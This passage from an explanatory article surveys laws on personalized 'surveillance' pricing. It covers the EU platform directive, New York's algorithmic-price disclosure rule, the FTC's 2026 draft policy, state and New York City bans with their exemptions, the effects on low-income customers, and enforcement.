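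But the directive doesn't ban variable pay or cap the share of each fare that a platform keeps. A platform could tell drivers exactly how it calculates their pay and still keep half of a fare. The directive also doesn't protect the British drivers in the Oxford study, since Britain has left the EU. And where a country has missed the deadline, drivers generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and have to wait for a national law.

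### Telling customers that a price is personal

Customers can't object to a personalized price if they don't know about it. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalize a price. A similar New York State law took effect on November 10, 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the disclosure must read, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state can fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation.

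The National Retail Federation, a trade group, had sued to stop the law. It argued that the state was violating shops' right to free speech by forcing them to deliver a misleading and ominous message. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, reasoning that the message was a plain statement of fact.

The law has already forced the *Washington Post* to tell readers that it used their personal data to set subscription prices, according to *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026). Some readers then brought a class action, which is still going on.

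But readers can't tell from the sentence whether they are paying more or less than other people. Suppose a hotel quotes a guest $150 and displays the notice. The guest can't tell that most people pay $120, or that the hotel used the guest's location rather than their booking history. The warning might still be useful to a guest who can easily book elsewhere, but it is less useful to someone with no other hotel to choose.

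### The FTC's draft policy

The FTC proposed its own approach on August 19, 2026. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes a draft statement on how the agency would enforce the existing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC says that Congress hasn't given it the authority to ban all personalized pricing. Instead, if a price depends on customers' personal data when they reasonably expect it not to, the company should clearly tell them so, and say how the price was personalized and what types of data were used. The comment period closed in September, and the FTC had not published a final version by mid-November.

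This goes further than New York's one-sentence notice. A company would probably mislead people if it only called a price "exclusive", but it might satisfy the rule by saying that it estimated the price from the customer's past purchases on the same account.

The draft's examples involve people who are easy to exploit. A food delivery company charges more when its data suggest that a customer can't leave home. A grocery chain charges a household more for milk because it has several children. A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when its data suggest an emergency. Many people would object to these prices even if the company disclosed them, since a patient who learns why the ride is expensive still has to pay for it. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether some personalized prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

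The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues that the agency should go beyond disclosure and limit companies' harmful uses of personal data. The protection in the draft's test also depends on people expecting everyone to pay the same price. If personalized prices become common enough, fewer people will reasonably expect that, and companies may have less to disclose.

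The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, asked the FTC whether it would treat every undisclosed personal price as deceptive or only those that are higher than normal. If only higher prices count, someone has to define the normal price. The group suggested using the retailer's real internal baseline. That would help with a shop that lists cereal at $6 but gives nearly everyone a personal $1 coupon. The real baseline is about $5, so a customer without a coupon pays extra even though the shop says it only gives discounts.

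### Where lawmakers have banned personal prices

American state lawmakers introduced more than 40 bills on surveillance or dynamic pricing in 2026, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. The main bans so far differ in how much of the economy they cover.

| Place | Latest status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Enacted in 2026 | Bans personal prices at food retailers and food delivery services |
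| Connecticut | Enacted in 2026 | Has a similar ban and also requires disclosure of personalized pricing |
| New Jersey | Signed July 23, 2026 | Bans personal prices for groceries |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Bans surveillance pricing |
| New York State | Passed June 4, 2026; unsigned in mid-November | Bans personal prices for most goods and services |
| New York City | Passed November 12, 2026; awaiting the mayor on December 4 | Bans personal prices for most goods and services |

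Several states started with groceries when restricting personalized prices, which suggests that lawmakers object to these prices most for necessities. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reports that Governor Mikie Sherrill had promised to ban personalized grocery prices.

New York State's One Fair Price Act would replace the state's disclosure law with a ban. Fines could reach $5,000 for a first violation and, for each later one, $20,000 or the profit from the violation, whichever is greater. Companies could still use dynamic pricing without personal data, but those that change prices more than once a day would have to say so and explain what the changes depend on. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to act on the bill. Smalley reports that advocates fear she will sign it but weaken it with amendments.

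New York City's ban looks more certain. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the council's vote, saying that companies should never use people's data as "a weapon against their own pocketbooks" (Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026)). The bill was still awaiting his signature on December 4, according to intro.nyc's tracking page, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Under the city's charter, it becomes law if he neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days of receiving it. The ban would take effect a year after becoming law, around the end of 2027.

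### Which differences the laws allow

Lawmakers who write a ban have to decide which price differences remain acceptable, and that decision reflects their own values. New York City's bill allows loyalty programs that customers choose to join. A café can give bigger discounts to people who have bought more coffee, as long as it doesn't combine their purchases with other personal data. So the bill accepts rewards for spending more at the same business, even though these don't help people who can rarely afford to buy there.

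The bill also allows discounts for groups such as veterans, older people and teachers, but only if customers volunteer their status, so a hotel can't infer from someone's searches that they are a student. This partly answers Steinberg's complaint that, with personal prices, Bill can do nothing to qualify for the lower price Alex gets. With these group discounts, he could at least find out what the hotel requires and check whether he qualifies.

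Insurance and prices based on a credit report are exempt. The council therefore lets companies charge people more for being riskier to serve, but not for being willing to pay more. That distinction is defensible, but it still allows companies to use imperfect measures of risk. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that drivers with perfect records but poor credit paid 115% more for car insurance than similar drivers with excellent credit.

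Under one bill, location data that customers provide don't count as personal data if a company uses them to calculate a trip or delivery fee or to assess local supply and demand. The New York State Senate's text of the state bill contains a similar exception. Both bills target prices based on who the customer is rather than on overall demand, so surge pricing remains legal, even when a cleaner can't afford the fare at midnight.

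Random price tests may also fall outside the bans, since Instacart said it used no personal data in the tests it has now ended. A court might have to decide whether using a customer's account or device to assign them to a test group counts as using personal data. Both New York bills deal with what customers pay, so they would not affect the take rates that the British drivers uncovered.

### Whether a ban would hurt poorer customers

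Businesses' main objection is that personal data often lead to lower prices. The Business Council of New York State (2026) argued that an earlier draft of the state ban would forbid, for example, later offering an extra 10% off to a shopper who looked at a winter coat and left without buying it. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, made the same argument about groceries in New York City.

The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026) describes more sympathetic cases, in which phone and utility companies can use customer data to spot people at risk of losing service and offer them a cheaper plan. The Partnership, which represents large employers, was criticizing the draft of the city bill considered in June, before the council settled on the final exemptions.

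The small hotel shows why the objection is reasonable. Its most profitable single price is $120, but the student would pay at most $90 and so gets no room. With a student discount, the hotel can charge the student $90 and the other two guests $120. All three get a room, and the hotel's profit rises from $160 to $210. The bill permits student discounts, so a ban needn't exclude the student.

Now suppose the third guest is a cleaner who would also pay at most $90. The cleaner has no student card, and the hotel may have no open discount that fits. Software that inferred the cleaner's budget from browsing history could have offered the room for $90, but the ban forbids this, so the room stays empty. Lists of acceptable groups favor people lawmakers consider deserving, and they leave out many people with little money. The hotel could offer the $90 price to anyone who proves they have a low income,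 but some people won't know about the offer or will be too embarrassed to use it.

Supporters of the bans can answer that software identifies people who will refuse a high price, whether or not they are poor. Geoghegan and colleagues cite the office supply chain Staples, which charged more in low-income neighborhoods, apparently because shoppers there had fewer competing stores nearby. Personal prices would help most customers in the ZipRecruiter and Liftago studies, but neither study shows that those customers are poor.

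The value of a discount also depends on the price it is taken from. A company can raise its basic price for everyone and then give different people different discounts. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), the head of the city's consumer protection agency asked the council to ensure that companies use data collected for a discount only for that discount, and not to raise other customers' prices.

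The objection is therefore most convincing when a company already knows that someone is struggling and contacts them with a cheaper offer. The city bill exempts prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorizes, which may cover some regulated utilities. Lawmakers could also allow offers aimed at customers in hardship, if the company never uses the same data to charge anyone more. The objection is weaker for the abandoned winter coat, because the discount goes to any shopper who hesitates, rich or poor.

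### Catching companies that break the rules

Nobody knows how common personalized prices are. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that they aren't widespread among mainstream retailers but are becoming more common, and that shoppers can hardly detect them because they see only the prices in their own browser. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that many of the companies under suspicion deny using them.

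A ban on something so hard to see depends heavily on who can investigate, which in New York City would be the consumer protection agency. Suppose a company makes an extra $2 on each personal price. A $1,000 fine for each violation would wipe out the gain if the agency caught more than one in 500, but even that many may be hard to find. The Partnership worries instead that fines could far exceed the harm to customers, since a company that set a million illegal prices could in theory owe $1 billion.

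If customers can sue, enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the agency's budget. New Jersey's law gives shoppers this right, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026), and Levine asked for the same right in the city bill. New York's legislators removed it from the state bill during negotiations, and American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) called on Hochul to put it back. But private lawsuits can also lead to settlements over technical mistakes. To limit that risk, the city bill gives small local businesses 30 days after a first violation to correct it and refund their customers.

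The city bill also borrows from European data rights. A business that offers custom discounts or uses surveillance pricing must let customers ask which personal data it considered in setting a price, and how. A shopper could learn little from one reply about what other people paid, but several hundred shoppers could compare their replies and prices, as the Uber drivers did with their trip records, and give the agency a reason to investigate. A company that secretly broke the ban would have a reason to leave information out of its replies, so the agency would still have to check them against the company's systems.
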